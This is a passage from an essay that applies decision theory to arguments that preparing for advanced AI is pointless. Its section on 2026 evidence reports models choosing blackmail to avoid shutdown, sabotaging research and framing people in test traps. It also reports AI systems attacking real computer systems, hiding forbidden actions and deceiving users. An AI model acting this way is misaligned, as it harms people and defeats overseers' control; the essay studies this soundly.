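The expected losses are still 20 and 6. Nights of the first and last kinds make up 98.5% of the total, and going to the shelter on those nights wastes 1 unit. The fatalist describes only these nights. The whole case for the shelter comes from the other 1.5% of nights, when going there saves a life. These are the pivotal cases, in which the outcome is good if people prepare and bad if they don't.

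A general test follows. Let *v* be the probability of a pivotal case, *L* the difference in value between the good outcome and the bad one, and *c* the cost of preparing. Preparation gains *L* in pivotal cases and costs *c* in every case, so on average it gains *v* × *L* − *c*. It is worth making when

*v* × *L* > *c*, or equivalently *v* > *c* / *L*.

If preparation can also backfire, as when a shelter collapses on people who would otherwise have lived, *v* must be the probability of a pivotal case minus the probability of a backfire.

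For the shelter, *c* / *L* is 1/1,000, or 0.1%, and *v* is fifteen times that. The same test gives the 50-point threshold for nuclear weapons, since arming lowers the value of each outcome by 50 and peace is worth 100 more than war. The test also applies to a fallacy in the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, in which a student reasons that studying for an exam is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail. Titelbaum assigns 20 units to passing without studying, 18 to passing after studying, −3 to failing without studying and −5 to failing after studying. Studying therefore lowers the value of each outcome by 2 units, and passing is worth 23 more than failing. The student should study if it raises his chance of passing by more than 2/23, or about 9 percentage points.

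To show that preparation is pointless, an either-way argument must therefore show that pivotal cases are rare enough for *v* to be below *c* / *L*. Listing two outcomes, as the fatalist does, is no evidence of that. Showing that most futures are hopeless or safe is not enough either, since 98.5% of the nights in the air-raid example were one or the other. For the country in the earlier example, with $1 trillion at stake, a $5 billion programme is worthwhile if the chance that it makes the difference is above 0.5%, while a programme that costs $500 billion would need a chance above 50%.

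Each kind of preparation also needs its own estimate of *v*, because negotiating a ban might change the outcome in a future where alignment work is hopeless.

Finding *v* is harder than using it. *Probabilities of Causation* (2013), by Jin Tian and Judea Pearl, defines the probability that an outcome "would respond to x both ways", happening with *x* and not happening without it. Nobody can observe this directly, because nobody can spend the same night both in bed and in the shelter. Even perfect statistics on death rates don't fully determine it. Death rates of 2% in bed and 0.5% in the shelter would fit a shelter that saves 1.5% of people and kills nobody, or one that saves 2% and kills 0.5% who would have been safe in bed. The decision depends only on the difference between the rates, which is 1.5 percentage points in both cases. But there are no death rates from earlier arrivals of advanced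 AI to compare, so people have to estimate the probability from how a preparation is supposed to work and how similar efforts turned out.

### When an either-way argument is sound

Some either-way arguments pass the test. Suppose that a village lies below a dam, and the villagers are thinking of building a wall of sandbags one metre high. Engineers have established that the river can flood the village only if the dam fails, and that a failure would put the village under five metres of water. The villagers can reason as follows:

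1. The dam will either fail or hold.
2. If it fails, the water will go over the wall and the wall will do no good.
3. If it holds, there will be no flood and the wall will do no good.
4. The wall has no effect on whether the dam fails.
5. So the wall is not worth building.

The argument is valid, and if the engineers are right it is sound. The two cases cover everything that could happen, the wall makes no difference to the outcome in either, and building it doesn't change the odds. But if the engineers are wrong and a partial failure could send half a metre of water through the village, there would be a third case, in which the wall would matter. Suppose the wall costs £20,000 and would prevent £2 million of damage in that case. A chance of partial failure above 1% would then justify building it. Even when the argument is sound, it applies only to the wall, and gives the villagers no reason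 to cancel an evacuation plan or stop repairing the dam.

An argument like this could be right about a particular piece of AI research. Imagine a team that could spend two years building a tool to inspect one neural network design. Suppose AI companies will either abandon that design before their systems become dangerous, or keep it and build an equally good tool themselves. If the team's work wouldn't influence which happens and would have no other benefits, the two years would be wasted. To know this, the team would need evidence about the companies' plans.

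*We're all in this together* respects the same condition by making an exception for money and power that influence which future comes about.

Reasoning by cases can also go wrong even when the cases are complete and the act doesn't affect them. Charlow discusses an example from the philosophers Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane in which floodwater is rising and ten miners are trapped, either all in shaft A or all in shaft B. Rescuers can block one shaft.

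| | Miners in A | Miners in B |
|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 live | 10 die |
| Block B | 10 die | 10 live |
| Block neither | 9 live | 9 live |

Dominance requires a single act to be best in every case. If the miners are in A, blocking shaft A is best, and if they are in B, blocking shaft B is best. These are two different acts, and neither is better than leaving both shafts open in both cases. Rescuers who have no idea where the miners are should block neither shaft, because that saves nine people, while blocking either one saves five on average at even odds.

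A critic can wrongly conclude that preparation is pointless because, in each scenario, something more specialised would have been better. Suppose a government could train officials to understand AI. If the main danger turns out to be engineered diseases, spending the money on vaccines would have done more good, and if it turns out to be attacks on computer networks, spending it on security would have. Training might still be the best choice for a government that doesn't know which danger it faces.

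### Whether the premises or the table is at fault

Charlow and Stalnaker would both reject the argument for smoking, but they disagree about where it goes wrong. Its premises are "if I get cancer, it's better to smoke" and "if I don't get cancer, it's better to smoke". Charlow thinks that, given his preferences, both are true in a natural sense. If you suppose that you will get cancer, you would prefer to smoke. He therefore has to explain how two true premises and an apparently valid form of argument can lead to a false conclusion.

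Stalnaker's approach to conditionals keeps the rules of logic that lead from the premises to the conclusion, so on that approach at least one premise must be false. Charlow reports that John Cantwell suggested why the premises might be false. On this approach, you find the value of smoking by looking at the situations most like the actual one in which you smoke. Because smoking causes cancer, some of those situations are very bad, so it isn't true that smoking is better. Charlow replies that people who understand the premises accept them in this setting, and that a theory is missing something if it can't account for the sense in which they are true.

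He thinks the mistake lies in how the table frames the decision. He calls a table "reasonable" only if the probability of each state given each act equals the probability of the state on its own. Reasoning by cases is valid for tables that meet this condition, and his logic does not cover the rest. The smoker's argument would be sound if smoking had nothing to do with cancer.

Charlow compares a person who relies on a bad table to someone who gives a claim a 60% chance of being true and also a 60% chance of being false. This person would pay 55 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the claim is true, and 55 cents for one that returns a dollar if it is false. Exactly one bet will pay out, so the person is certain to lose 10 cents. In both examples, people who follow their own commitments reach a conclusion they would reject.

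Cantwell (2006), in *The Logic of Dominance Reasoning*, shows why the disagreement makes little difference in practice. If the conditionals are about what is the case (indicative), a dominance argument is valid only with an added assumption of independence. If they are about what would be the case (subjunctive), true premises are enough, but independence is important in arguing that the premises are true. The same distinction applies to the claim "if there is a catastrophe, preparation will have been useless." It may only describe the cases where a catastrophe happens, which makes it easy to accept, but then the conclusion doesn't follow. If it means that preparation would not have prevented the catastrophe, it supports the conclusion but needs evidence.

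### Newcomb's problem

Decision theorists disagree about what kind of independence dominance requires. Jeffrey required probabilistic independence, meaning that learning which act someone has chosen shouldn't change the probability of any state. Others require only that the act have no causal influence on the states. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes this as a fundamental difference between evidential decision theory and causal decision theory.

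The two differ in a puzzle that philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to physicist William Newcomb. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A very reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and has left it empty if it predicted that you would take both.

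| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 in each column. Causal decision theorists accept this argument because the predictor has already acted, so your choice can't change what is in the opaque box. Evidential decision theorists reject it because your choice is strong evidence of what the predictor did. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take only the opaque box get $990,000 on average, and people who take both get $11,000.

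Gibbard and Harper (1981) gave a standard statement of the causal view in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*. They held that a person facing a major decision should ask, for each possible act, what would happen if they performed it. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, argue that the causal version of the dominance principle has counterexamples, although they still defend taking both boxes on other grounds.

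A defender of an either-way argument might try to use the causal side of this dispute, arguing that preparation is correlated with good outcomes but doesn't cause them. In an example from Titelbaum, a drinker at a bar wants a third cocktail but worries that people who order a third are more likely to become smokers. If the link exists only because an addictive personality leads to both, refusing the drink does nothing to prevent smoking, and a causal theorist would order it. Perhaps cautious societies likewise tend both to prepare for AI and to avoid disasters, while the preparation itself does nothing to prevent them.

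If that were true, causal decision theorists could use the dominance argument against preparation. But it is a surprising factual claim, since much preparation, such as looking for dangerous flaws before release, can obviously affect what happens. When an act works by causing a better outcome, neither theory lets us treat the outcome as fixed while comparing the acts. Causal and evidential theorists agree that Charlow was right to stop smoking, and they get the same expected losses in the air raid, 20 in bed and 6 in the shelter.

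## The argument that alignment is either easy or impossible

Unlike fatalism, the easy-or-impossible argument starts from a claim about the technical problem:

1. Alignment is either easy or so hard that no available effort will solve it.
2. If it is easy, AI developers will manage it in the ordinary course of making products that people want.
3. If it is that hard, extra effort will fail.
4. So extra effort on alignment makes no difference.

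Few people state the whole argument, but some hold one half of it. Yann LeCun expects ordinary countermeasures to be enough, while Roman Yampolskiy compares aligning advanced AI to building a perpetual motion machine. Someone who can't decide which of them is right may conclude that effort is wasted either way. That follows only if pivotal cases, in which effort decides the outcome, are very rare, and premise 1 amounts to a claim that they are.

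The best case for premise 1 is that nobody knows even roughly how hard alignment is. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (Martin, 2023) recounts how Chris Olah of Anthropic compared the possibilities to projects ranging from building a steam engine to settling P versus NP, a famous problem in computer science. Suppose alignment could take anywhere from 10 to 10 million researcher-years, with each factor of ten equally likely. Wherever the world's effort now stands in that range, doubling it would turn failure into success in only about 5% of cases, because a doubling covers 0.3 of the range's six factors of ten. In the other 95%, either the original effort was already enough or twice as much is still too little.

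Most cases may well not be pivotal, but 5% is a large probability when the stakes are high. For the country in the earlier example, with $1 trillion depending on the outcome, it would be worth $50 billion. Even a 10% increase in effort would have a 0.7% chance of making the difference, worth about $7 billion. Not knowing how hard alignment is therefore doesn't support premise 1. Its defenders need evidence that the difficulty lies at one of the extremes.

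### What lies between easy and impossible

Martin turned Olah's comparison into a ten-level scale. Each level describes what would be enough to align transformative AI, roughly defined as AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

| Level | What is enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training, because systems naturally follow the common-sense meaning of their instructions |
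| 2 | Human feedback: people rate a model's answers, and training favours the kind they rate highly |
| 3 | Constitutional AI, which adds feedback from AI systems to cover cases that human raters miss |
| 4 | Scalable oversight, in which AI helps people supervise work they could not check alone |
| 5 | Scalable oversight, with AI systems also doing research on how to improve it |
| 6 | Oversight with interpretability tools, which look inside a model for signs of deception |
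| 7 | Experiments on dangerous but contained systems, to learn why misalignment arises |
| 8 | Theory that researchers work out in advance, because experiments are useless or unsafe |
| 9 | A replacement for deep learning, the technique behind today's AI |
| 10 | Nothing |

Developers can rely on how a system behaves only at levels 1 to 3, because from level 4 a system that understands its situation may have learned to produce whatever its human raters like. From level 8, systems become more capable so suddenly that earlier methods stop working. Martin suspects that the biggest jumps in difficulty are between levels 5 and 6 and between levels 7 and 8.

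Premise 1 requires levels 4 to 7 to be very unlikely. The scale doesn't show that they are likely, since four levels out of ten could still share 1% of the probability. Martin offers the order as his own best guess, and commenters on the post disputed it. johnswentworth argued that merely prompting a model might work in worlds too hard for human feedback, because human feedback rewards deception. The example given was a simulated hand that only appeared to grasp a ball. Joseph Bloom doubted that it helps to rank problems nobody has observed by which untested solution would work on them. These objections are good reasons to distrust the scale's details, and also to doubt anyone who is sure that the true difficulty isn't in the middle levels.

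Whether alignment is impossible also depends on the goal. The goal could be a method that works however capable AI becomes, or just one that can align a system powerful enough to reduce the overall danger, for example by strengthening cyberdefence or exposing misbehaviour in other systems. Martin reports that Jan Leike and others know of no method of the first kind but think the second would be enough. So even if it were proved that nobody can align a superintelligence, people might still be able to align a weaker system that helps.

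The difficulty of alignment may also change over time, which the "easy or impossible" argument overlooks. In 2023 Martin placed GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, between levels 2 and 3, but thought the next version might need level 5. If he is right that more capable systems can be harder to align, alignment could be easy one year and hard the next, and developers would have to keep their alignment methods ahead of their systems' capabilities.

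### How much a little more effort buys

A simple curve shows how sure an opponent of preparation has to be. Measure effort and difficulty in the same units, and suppose that the probability of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(effort − difficulty)).

When effort equals difficulty, *p* is 0.5. It is close to 0 when effort falls far short of difficulty and close to 1 when effort far exceeds it. Plotted against effort, *p* forms an S-shaped curve. The slope of the curve, which is the rate at which *p* rises with effort, is *p*(1 − *p*).

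| Chance of success now | Slope | Gain from 0.1 units more effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.1 percentage points |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.9 points |
| 50% | 0.25 | 2.5 points |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.9 points |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 0.1 points |

The easy-or-impossible argument is right that effort helps less when alignment is almost certain to succeed or almost certain to fail. A small amount of effort raises the chance of success about 25 times as much when that chance is 50% as when it is 1% or 99%. But the benefit falls slowly as the chance moves away from 50%. The country's $5 billion programme is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by at least half a percentage point. If it buys 0.1 units of effort, it does so for any starting chance between about 5% and 95%. An opponent who thinks alignment will probably succeed, or will probably fail, therefore needs to be much more certain before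 the programme is a waste.

Nobody has measured this curve for AI, and the true one could have jumps or flat stretches. If it is roughly right, people who think success is unlikely can be misled by considering only the next unit of effort. Starting from 1%, five units raise the chance to about 3%, 7%, 17%, 36% and 60%, so the first adds less than two percentage points and the fifth adds 24. A donor who can afford only one unit might reasonably spend the money elsewhere, but a group of governments that could afford all five should not.

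This arithmetic supports one version of the argument. Imagine a forecaster who thinks it equally likely that alignment is easy, with a 99% chance of success, or nearly impossible, with a 1% chance. Her overall estimate is 50%, where the curve is steep, but both of the cases she considers lie where it is flat, so a little more effort gains her only 0.1 percentage points. An overall estimate of 50% is therefore no evidence that more effort would help much. That depends on how much probability she gives to the cases in between.

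Even a small chance that alignment is difficult but possible can justify working on it. Suppose she puts 30% on alignment being easy, 30% on it being impossible and 40% on something in between, where a programme of work would raise the chance of success from 40% to 50%. The work makes no difference in the easy and impossible cases, so her overall chance of success rises from 46% to 50%, a gain worth $40 billion to the country. A $5 billion programme with this effect would be a waste only if she put less than 5% on the middle case.

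A critic could answer that alignment work sometimes does harm. Martin accepts this for methods that fall short of what the true level requires. Such methods make a system look aligned and make it easier to sell, which may speed up development while hiding the problem. Suppose that, in the forecaster's impossible cases, superficially successful alignment work reduces the chance that people see the danger and build nothing from 20% to 15%. That removes 1.5 points overall, cutting the gain from 4 points to 2.5. The objection is strong against work that only makes models seem well behaved, but much weaker against tests that reveal misbehaviour, since those make people more likely to stop.

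### When easy problems go unsolved

Even if alignment is easy because a workable method exists, somebody still has to use it properly. At Martin's level 2, human feedback is enough when developers apply it diligently, but a company racing a competitor may not do so. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center (ARC), considers it fairly likely that existing methods could in principle work all the way to broadly superhuman AI, but that AI takes over anyway because developers implement them badly.

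Defenders of premise 2 can reply that companies have good commercial reasons to be careful, since customers don't want software that lies to them. This incentive applies to faults that customers notice and can blame on the company. It gives weaker protection against faults that harm people other than customers, or that stay hidden until a system is powerful enough for one failure to be a disaster.

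An aligned system can also be dangerous because it works as intended. A system that faithfully pursues its user's aims will help a general plan a coup unless someone has built in limits that are hard to remove. As Martin points out, the risk of misuse doesn't depend on how hard alignment was, so it is a larger share of the total risk when alignment is easy. Even without malice, obedient systems could pursue crude goals, such as raising a company's share price, with bad results for everyone else. Laws about who may control powerful AI, and for what purposes, would address these problems. Easy alignment would therefore be a reason to move money from alignment research into developing such laws rather than to stop preparing.

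### When the problem has no solution

If nobody can align a superintelligence, building one would lead to catastrophe, so not building one becomes far more valuable. Suppose a treaty reduces the chance that anyone builds one by one percentage point. The treaty mainly risks losing the technology's benefits if alignment is easy, but if alignment is impossible, it prevents a disaster in one case out of a hundred, which is worth $10 billion to the country in the example.

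The opponent must therefore also assume, as a local fatalist does, that nobody can stop a superintelligence from being built. Christiano partly supports this assumption. He thinks that delaying uncontrollable AI by four years would be very challenging and probably wouldn't happen, even after dramatic evidence of danger, but that people might gain months or years.

"Impossible" can also mean impossible by a deadline. At level 9, alignment is impossible for systems based on deep learning but may be possible for some other kind of AI. At level 8, it may be possible after decades of theoretical work but not within five years. In both cases, slowing down gives research a chance it would not otherwise have, so restraint and research are each more useful when combined.

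### Planning for several levels at once

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is an early public example of a company planning without assuming it knows how hard alignment is. It describes three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing methods such as human feedback and Constitutional AI are already largely sufficient, and Anthropic might turn to helping policymakers with AI's social and political effects. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is possible but a large scientific effort can avert it, and Anthropic would look for safe ways to train powerful systems. In the pessimistic one, alignment is essentially unsolvable, and Anthropic would gather evidence of this and "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AI.

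The plan relies on research into better methods for making systems safe and better ways to tell how safe they are. Both have some use in every scenario. Even in the pessimistic one, repeated failure to make systems safe would help persuade governments that nobody can make them safe. As with the trapped miners, a policy can be the best overall without being the best for any particular case.

Its weak point is that someone has to recognise the pessimistic scenario in time. Anthropic warned that a pessimistic scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist, and concluded that it should act as though it might be in a pessimistic scenario until it had sufficient evidence to the contrary. That standard is hard for Anthropic to meet because it earns its money by building these systems.

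People at Anthropic have since reported progress on alignment without claiming to have solved it. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment there, wrote that most current language models are "pretty well aligned" but that he remained very worried about future ones (*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, 2025). Six months later, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) presented some of the company's most encouraging results but still described aligning superintelligent models as "an unsolved problem".

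### Working at very low odds

Some people are close to certain that alignment will fail and work on it anyway. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the best-known defence of doing so in 2022, when he proposed that humanity should aim for "death with dignity". Jeffrey Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, sums up the proposal in three claims: humanity is very likely doomed, it should maximise its log odds of survival, and the way to do that is to think in terms of dignity.

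Odds are the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure, so a 1% chance is odds of 1 to 99. Log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. On the S-shaped curve, the log odds equal effort minus difficulty, so each unit of effort raises them by the same amount however bad the situation is. Someone who aims to raise the log odds can therefore make as much progress at 0.01% as at 50%. *MIRI's death with dignity but in 80 seconds* presents this goal as a way to help people who need to believe that success is likely before they will work. It says they can either change their beliefs, which is wishful thinking, or change their goal, which has risks of its own.

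Measuring progress in log odds can obscure how much the work achieves. Raising the chance of survival from 0.01% to 0.02% doubles the odds, as does raising it from 33% to 50%, but the first gain is a hundredth of a percentage point and the second is 17 points. This makes no difference when choosing between two projects whose final chances of success are known, because the one with the higher log odds also has the higher probability. But it matters to someone who is unsure how hard alignment is, because averaging log odds gives nearly hopeless cases as much weight as those where effort does the most good. Measuring the gain in probability is safer, and it can still favour working at terrible odds. If success were worth $1 trillion, an extra 0.01% chance of it would be worth $100 million, ten times the cost of a $10 million project that really did double a 0.01% chance.

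Yudkowsky also objected to a more reckless version of the easy-or-impossible argument, in which someone with a wild plan reasons that everyone will die anyway if it can't work, and so acts as if it will. He thought such plans usually do harm and take resources from people who would otherwise be ready to use unexpected luck. Ladish disagrees with him mostly about morale. He finds talk of dignity depressing and prefers to talk about "outs", the card-game term for cards that could still win a losing hand. Both conclude that people should keep working.

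### Evidence from 2026

Recent experiments provide evidence on whether alignment is easy by testing whether good behaviour that a model learns in one setting carries over to others. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes chose blackmail in fictional scenarios to stop engineers from shutting them down. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that Claude 4 did this mainly because nearly all its safety training had used ordinary chat, while the scenarios put the model in charge of software tools.

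They then tried several ways of closing the gap in Claude Sonnet 4. They compared these by measuring how often the model misbehaved in three kinds of trap, which gave it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. They counted training text in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
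| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar traps | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also gives ethical reasons | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More examples with reasons | about 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The advice had little in common with the traps, since a human faced the dilemma and the model only discussed it. Yet training on it worked as well as training on 28 times as much text that closely resembled the test, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit. When the researchers skipped a final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), misbehaviour rose to 19%. In a separate experiment, training a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems behaving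 well cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In tests on smaller models, such gains lasted through a later stage of training.

To an optimist, this looks like levels 2 and 3 of Martin's scale. A serious fault turned out to have an ordinary cause, and a modest amount of well-chosen text nearly removed it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that AI-designed training methods reduced ten known faults and carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The optimist expects that if a few researchers can do this with current tools, companies will deal with later faults too.

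A pessimist can point to other findings by Kutasov and colleagues. Misbehaviour was much more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests the good behaviour was partly tied to the Claude character. An earlier production model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, almost never blackmailed anyone after training on similar traps, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than its successor, Claude Opus 4.5, so the training had mostly improved its behaviour on the test. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out dangerous behaviour that their evaluations miss, and that they lack systematic evidence on how the methods work in more capable models.

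Both sides cite the same results, but these don't settle the matter, because good results with today's models are likely whether alignment later proves easy or hard. Suppose someone thinks the two equally likely, and would have expected results this good 90% of the time if alignment is easy and 60% of the time if it is hard. The results should raise their estimate that it is easy from 50% to 60%, which is far from the near-certainty that the easy-or-impossible argument requires.

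In December, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gave a less optimistic account from another team at Anthropic. It said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Newer models can also do more of their thinking without writing it down, it reported, which makes them harder to monitor by reading their reasoning. It added that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey's team has shifted from its long-term goal of fully understanding how models work to more urgent problems.

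Lindsey's findings are compatible with those of Kutasov and colleagues, who also found that the obvious kind of training generalises badly. An optimist would say that researchers now know which training carries over and which doesn't, and that Lindsey's team is building the tools to check. A pessimist would say that the same company still sees narrow effects seven months after learning how to get broad ones, and that needing tools to look inside models puts the problem nearer to level 6 than level 3.

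OpenAI supplied a different kind of evidence in September, when it cancelled the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked of it without checking back. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that OpenAI had expected to launch the model in October, and that people expected it to be much better at handling tasks without human help.

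Optimists can fairly count this as a success. Tests found the fault before the model reached the public, and a company under heavy competitive pressure gave up a product because of it. That supports premise 2, at least for faults that tests can detect, although the tests exist only because people had already worked on alignment. Pessimists will point out that one of the best-funded developers in the world unintentionally trained a deceptive model, and will ask what happens when a model deceives too well for the tests to catch it. The decision shows that OpenAI could recognise this failure, but not how many others go undetected.

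The best evidence for the claim that effort makes no difference comes from a comment on *Returning to ARC*. The commenter argues that most supposed alignment methods are just ordinary training for usefulness, and that recent cybersecurity incidents occurred at roughly similar rates across companies' models, even though some companies had invested much more in alignment. If so, the extra investment achieved very little. But companies differ in many other ways, including how they use their models and how closely they look for incidents. In a fairer test, Kutasov and colleagues compared versions of the same model with different training and found that the training made a large difference to the behaviour they measured.

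Christiano's own estimates put a good deal of probability between easy and impossible. He gives existing methods a 20–30% chance of breaking down before broadly superhuman AI, meaning that nobody could get competitive work out of a system without it taking over. In the remaining 70–80%, the methods could work in principle, but a great deal depends on how well developers apply them. ARC is trying to prepare a backup in case they break down, by finding ways to explain mathematically why a neural network behaves as it does. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time, and thinks its work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. The project will probably fail, but in the example of the country, that reduction of 0.4 percentage points would be worth $4 billion.

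## The argument that advanced AI is inevitable whatever anyone does

Even if nobody can align a superintelligence, people can choose not to build one. Those who think advanced AI is inevitable reply that someone will build it anyway, so efforts to stop or steer it are wasted. Unlike fatalism, which would apply equally to any future event, this argument depends on claims about how technology develops, which historical evidence can support or weaken.

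### The case that Mechanize makes

The founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, have given an unusually direct statement of the argument. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, ask whether to build AI agents that do entire jobs or tools that merely assist human workers, and conclude that the choice is a false one. Their reasoning has five steps:

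1. Each technology depends on earlier ones, and a problem often has only one efficient solution, so societies develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order.
2. Once the prerequisites for a technology exist, somebody soon invents it.
3. When a technology offers quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages, attempts to prevent it fail.
4. AI that can fully replace human workers will offer such advantages.
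5. So somebody will build it, and the only real choice is whether to hasten it or wait for others to do so.

They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. People can put barriers in the way, but these only delay the water.

Barnett and colleagues' main evidence for the first two steps is that people often invent the same thing independently. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both discovered the modern method of smelting aluminium in 1886. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones. Barnett and colleagues also point out that the Aztecs and the Spanish had been separated for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, currency, tax officials and standing armies. As a recent example, they estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020,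 only two years before OpenAI trained it.

These cases are good evidence that inventors are replaceable. If Bell had given up, people would still have had telephones, probably at about the same time. The same cases are much weaker evidence that a society cannot refuse a technology, because nobody was trying to stop Bell or Gray. A list of inventions also leaves out everything that people could have invented but didn't.

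In *Technocalvinism*, Drago supplies some of the missing cases. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport. The Incas loaded cargo onto llamas instead of hitching the animals to carts. In the second century BC, Greek craftsmen built a mechanical computer to track the heavens, and nobody built anything as complex until at least the fourteenth century AD. *No True Scotland* adds Cahokia, a powerful hierarchical society in North America that had no writing, one of the inventions that Barnett and colleagues expect separate civilisations to reach.

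A determinist can reply that wheels and writing did arrive in the end. Drago objects that this makes the theory impossible to test, since its defenders can always say that a missing technology will appear later. His own examples also have a weakness, because the Aztecs had no neighbours with carts, whereas AI companies and governments watch their rivals closely. Competition may prevent a society from going without a useful invention for centuries, as an isolated one can. The argument about AI therefore depends mostly on its third step, which is about competition.

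### Whether, when, in what form and under whose control

Someone who calls advanced AI inevitable may mean that it will certainly arrive, that it will arrive by a particular date, that it will take a particular form, or that particular people will control it. Evidence for the first claim does little to support the other three.

Barnett and colleagues accept that people may be able to delay a transformative technology or regulate its use. Their essay ends by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable". Drago compares this to Karl Marx, who considered revolution a law of history but still wrote a pamphlet to bring it about. The invitation doesn't strictly contradict the claim of inevitability, because a technology could be certain to arrive without its date being fixed. But if a few more engineers can bring the date forward, they can presumably also delay it by withholding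 their work.

Even if advanced AI is certain to arrive, changing the date can matter a great deal. Suppose a treaty could only postpone it from 2030 to 2035. If five more years of research raised the chance of a good outcome from 60% to 65%, the treaty would be worth $50 billion to a country with $1 trillion at stake. Delay also has downsides, including deaths that better medicine would have prevented. Barnett and colleagues think the benefits of automation are so large that hastening it is better than delaying it. That may be right, but their argument assumes that delay is possible.

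*Water Above the Ocean* takes a technological determinist view, but argues that how an outcome comes about matters even when the outcome is certain. The essay argues that Britain was always going to lose its empire because it was too small to keep running one. Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while Indian independence displaced millions and killed hundreds of thousands. The essay expects automation to lead to a similar outcome however it happens, but argues that some ways of getting there are better than others, and that speeding it up leaves society less time to adapt.

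Drago uses renewable energy as an example of people choosing which form a technology takes. Governments and investors paid for it before it could compete with coal and oil, and it became competitive as experience in making it lowered the price. He hopes that people can do the same for AI that helps workers instead of replacing them. Barnett and colleagues expect such tools to lose in the long run. A person with a vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, they say, whereas a factory can build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. Drago admits that he cannot guarantee success, and part of his case is out of date. He relied on AI agents being poor in 2025, but a year later they were speeding up AI research. His example still shows that early support can change which technology wins. But solar panels produce the same electricity as coal plants, while a tool that needs a human operator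 may never match one that doesn't.

Even if someone is certain to build advanced AI, who will control it is a separate question. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, relies on a kind of inevitability when he defends building AI at all. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that not building it either deprives humanity of the benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". He assumes that somebody will build it, but concludes that it matters greatly who builds it and how carefully. A person who accepted his premise would have more reason to prepare.

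### Technologies that people slowed or refused

Barnett and colleagues discuss several attempts at restraint. The table includes these and some further history of nuclear power and supersonic airliners.

| Technology | Attempt at restraint | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Printing | Catholic monarchies licensed and censored printers | Protestantism grew anyway |
| Industrial machinery | Britain banned exports in the early 19th century | Smugglers took the designs abroad |
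| Strong encryption | The United States treated it as a munition in the 1990s | Software spread online and the policy collapsed within five years |
| Nuclear power | Austrians voted in 1978 not to start up a finished plant, and Germany closed its last reactors in 2023 | Neither country now generates any, while France gets about two-thirds of its electricity from it |
| Supersonic airliners | The US Congress ended funding in 1971, and regulators banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973 | Concorde retired in 2003 without a successor |
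| Human cloning | Many countries banned it | Nobody is known to have cloned a person |

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts gave a longer list of technologies that people have held back in her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*. It includes vaccines against strep A, which US regulators kept out of human trials for about three decades, and geoengineering.

Nuclear power shows that countries with similar economies can make opposite choices about the same technology. Barnett and colleagues reply that nuclear power was easy to give up because coal, gas and hydroelectric power do the same job at a similar price. The same reply works for supersonic airliners, since slower planes reach the same cities for less money. Barnett and colleagues treat human cloning as a real but weak exception, because a country that cloned its best scientists would wait decades for any advantage,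 and only about one generation has passed since cloning people became feasible. That is a fair reason to doubt that the ban will last forever, but a delay of one generation would be an enormous success for anyone trying to prepare for superintelligence.

Drago complains that the theory began as a claim about technology in general and narrowed to one about technologies that give a decisive advantage. If the only sign of a decisive advantage is that nobody managed to stop the technology, no case could count against the theory. To avoid this, its defenders need to judge whether a technology gives a decisive advantage before they know whether anyone stopped it.

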